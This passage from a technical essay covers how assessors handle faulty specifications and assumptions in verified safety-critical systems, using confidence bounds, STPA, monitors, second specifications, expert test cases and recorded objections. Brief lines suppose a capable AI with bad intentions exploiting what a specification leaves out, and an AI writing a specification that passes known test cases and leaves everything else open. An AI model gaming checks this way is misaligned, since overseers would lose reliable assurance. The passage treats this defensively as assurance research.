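| Misunderstood requirement, and engineers changed the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement, and nobody changed anything | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 (20%) | 25 (13%) |

In the misunderstood cases, the software did what it was supposed to but surprised its users. Without those cases, the shares fall to 12% and 10%. An assessor can reasonably conclude that faulty specifications are common among serious failures, but not that any particular specification has a 44% chance of being wrong.

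### One per cent of doubt

Let A mean "the specification and the assumptions are adequate". A proof can give a figure for the probability of harm only if A is true. The overall probability is:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Nobody knows P(harm | not A), but it can't be more than 1, so:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(not A)

Suppose a proof puts the probability of harm over a system's lifetime at 10⁻⁹, and the assessor has 1% doubt about the assumptions the proof depends on. The upper bound on the probability of harm is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is ten million times the proved figure. Lowering the proved figure to 10⁻¹² would leave the bound at about 1%, whereas halving the doubt would halve the bound.

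Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright applied this reasoning to safety arguments in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment* (2007). Suppose an assessor is 1 − x confident that a safety system fails at most a fraction y of the times it is needed. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the assessor is right and always fails if the assessor is wrong, so the chance that it fails the next time it is needed is x + y − xy. The assessor therefore has to be about 99.91% sure of an argument for one failure in 10,000 to justify a claim of one in 1,000.

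Most systems depend on several assumptions, and the doubts add up. With seven independent assumptions, each 99% certain, the chance that at least one is false is about 7%.

The worst case, in which harm is certain if assumption A is false, is often too pessimistic. Boeing's assumption about pilots was always false, but the 737 MAX fleet flew about 500,000 hours before a sensor failure exposed the error. That suggests a P(harm | not A) of roughly two in a million per flight hour, although one accident is a poor basis for a rate. If the assumption has a 1% chance of being false, this term contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still 20 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The worst case is more realistic for a capable AI system with bad intentions, because the system would search for whatever the specification left out, so harm would not depend on a chance failure.

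However, nobody can measure the 1%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. The bound is more useful for deciding where to work next than as a number on a certificate. Once the proved figure is far below the doubt, more proof hardly helps, so the assessor should look for omissions instead.

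### Listing hazards before reading the specification

An assessor who reads the specification first is likely to think of the hazards it already covers. The assessor can avoid this by doing the hazard analysis first and then comparing the results with the specification. For a similar reason, Amster and colleagues hid the requirement from the model that translated specifications into English.

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis suited to software because it doesn't assume that accidents require something to break. The analyst lists the harms to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks in which situations it would be unsafe to give the command, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or end it at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out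 how each of these unsafe cases could arise.

Suppose the maker of a driverless train has proved that the door controller meets this specification: "Open the doors only when the measured wheel speed is zero." The table applies STPA to the command "open the doors".

| How the command could be unsafe | Situation | Does the specification prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives it | The train has stopped beyond the end of the platform | No |
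| The controller leaves it out | The train has stopped in a tunnel with a fire on board | No |
| The controller gives it too early | The train is still rolling into the station | Yes, if the wheel speed is right |
| The controller ends it too soon | A passenger is still in the doorway when the doors close | No |

Opening the doors away from a platform is dangerous in the first situation and necessary in the second, so somebody has to decide how the controller distinguishes them. For the third, the analyst asks how the controller could register a moving train as stopped. If the brakes lock the wheels on icy rails, the train slides with a wheel speed of zero. The doors can then open while the train is moving, even though the controller meets its specification. Sliding tyres caused a similar problem in the A320's braking logic at Warsaw.

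The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, reports that in comparisons STPA found the causes that older methods found and many more, often in software or where nothing had failed. In some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's own developers.

Much of the work in STPA requires knowledge of trains, tunnels and passengers, not of the controller's program, so an assessor can do it for a system they couldn't have built. But STPA examines only the commands and signals in the diagram. In the verified firewall that leaks its key through response times, no command is unsafe, so an analyst would find the leak only by thinking of response time as a signal. A designer more capable than the assessor may know of more such channels.

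### Assumptions with owners and monitors

Once the hazard analysis has produced assumptions such as "the wheels turn whenever the train moves", the assessor can ask for a list of them. Each assumption needs an owner, who has to act when it stops being true, and a monitor that checks it while the system is in use. The owners and monitors in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Owner | Monitor |
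|---|---|---|
| Pushes on the turnstile are at least 760 ms apart | The zoo's maintenance engineer | The controller records the time between pushes |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | The car maker's safety team | Cars on the road record how hard the vehicles ahead brake |
| Pilots counter a false MCAS activation within four seconds | Boeing's specialists on pilot behaviour | Airlines report flight-recorder data for every activation |

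The last monitor might have given a warning, because the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed needed minutes to deal with MCAS. However, Boeing would have had only a few hours to act on the data from that flight.

Spacecraft engineers regularly learn about requirements from unexpected events. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski describe a spacecraft that couldn't easily determine its position because an unexpected outflow of debris had temporarily blinded it. Engineers then added requirements to help it withstand similar events. Lutz and Mikulski warn against expecting to know every requirement early on.

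Use in the field can also expose faults outside the specification. Huang and colleagues describe CoCon, a system for managing academic conferences. Its developers proved that it kept information confidential, but during its second conference the unverified web interface caused a bug that could reveal private information, and users ran into it.

Monitoring is a slow way to reduce doubt about rare events. If n hours pass without a violation, the assessor can be 95% confident that violations occur less than about 3/n times per hour, provided conditions stay the same. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year without a violation, would establish a limit of one violation per million hours after a year. Establishing a limit of one per billion hours would take a thousand years. Monitoring also can't check an assumption that nobody listed.

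An assessor can use a monitor without understanding the system, because the monitor measures the world. But the monitor must be independent of the system. A monitor that read only the Cruise car's own list of detected objects would have found no pedestrian under the car.

### A second specification

Assessors can also look for omissions by having a separate team write a specification from the same requirement. If both specifications are formal, a program can often search for a case that one allows and the other forbids. For example, if the second specification for the train were "Open the doors only at a platform", the program would report a train stopped in a tunnel with its doors open. The assessor then has to judge only that case, which takes much less skill than writing either specification. This method also works on long specifications if the program can handle them.

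Comparisons of specifications exposed Cryspen's wrong decompression formula and the misplaced bracket in the triangle problem.

Two teams tend to make the same omissions. Prokop cites an experiment by Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which several programs written from one specification failed together substantially more often than independent programs would. Prokop concludes that teams should start from different requirements and keep their testing separate. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes for *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, and found that people recognize the problem but have no preferred protection against it.

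Suppose each team has a 10% chance of overlooking icy rails. If the teams are independent, both overlook them 1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a shared source, such as a sensor manual that doesn't mention ice, both overlook them about 5% of the time. Two copies of the same AI model probably share even more of their oversights, although they can write the second specification very cheaply.

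Littlewood and Wright studied a related question, how much a second line of argument adds to a safety case. In one plausible example, the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level, but in other cases a second argument that fully supported the claim lowered overall confidence. For instance, a long run of tests without failure may make an assessor suspect that the test equipment misses failures.

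### Cases for domain experts

Train operators may not be able to read a formal specification, but they can say what a train should do in a particular situation. An assessor can collect these judgments and compare them with what the specification requires. This is the spec-testing proof of Goldweber and colleagues, with cases chosen by people who know the work. Spec-testing proofs are one of the methods that exposed bugs in real verified systems.

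Disagreements are informative even when the specification is right. In one of the rover tests that Lutz and Mikulski classified, the tester expected a component to reject commands sent while it was off. Instead, the component carried them out when it restarted, as required. An operator on a mission could easily make the tester's mistake, so engineers had reason to document the behaviour.

Experts can judge only the situations presented to them. Boeing's expert test pilots used a simulator that left out the sensor failure. The incidents Prokop calls unknown-unknowns include launch vehicles that broke up or lost control because engineers had modelled the aerodynamics incorrectly. Experts working from the same models might have approved the specifications. The Roissy developers rigorously checked their formal requirements by hand but still weren't completely sure that the requirements captured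 what people needed.

This method suits an assessor who is weaker than the maker, because judging an outcome doesn't require knowing how the system produces it. The assessor should keep some cases secret, because an AI system that has seen them all could write a specification that gives the expected verdict on each and leaves everything else open. The method works less well when the outcome is hard to judge, as with a DNA sequence that no biologist has seen before.

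### Recorded objections

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes objections part of the safety case. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence. The maker has to refute it with further evidence, change the system or the argument, or record it as a remaining risk that somebody accepts. An answer can attract defeaters of its own:

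- Claim: the doors open only when the train has stopped.
- Defeater: the wheels can lock on icy rails.
- Answer: a radar under the train also measures its speed over the ground.
- Defeater to the answer: snow can cover the radar.

Bloomfield and Rushby want to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. This bias has badly weakened safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

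There is little evidence yet of how many faults assessors find by recording defeaters that an ordinary review would miss. The practice also works only if someone has the doubt and someone else takes it seriously. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations but dismissed the concern. A record would at least have shown later assessors that the dismissal depended on an untested assumption about pilots, and someone could have reopened the question when Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

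An assessor can ask AI systems to raise objections too. A poor objection wastes some time but doesn't make the system less safe, so the assessor doesn't need to trust whoever raised it. But answers from a more capable maker may be persuasive and wrong, so the assessor can refuse to close an objection until the answer rests on something they can check, such as a proof of a short statement, a measurement or a trial of their own choosing. Objections without such an answer stay open and count towards P(not A).
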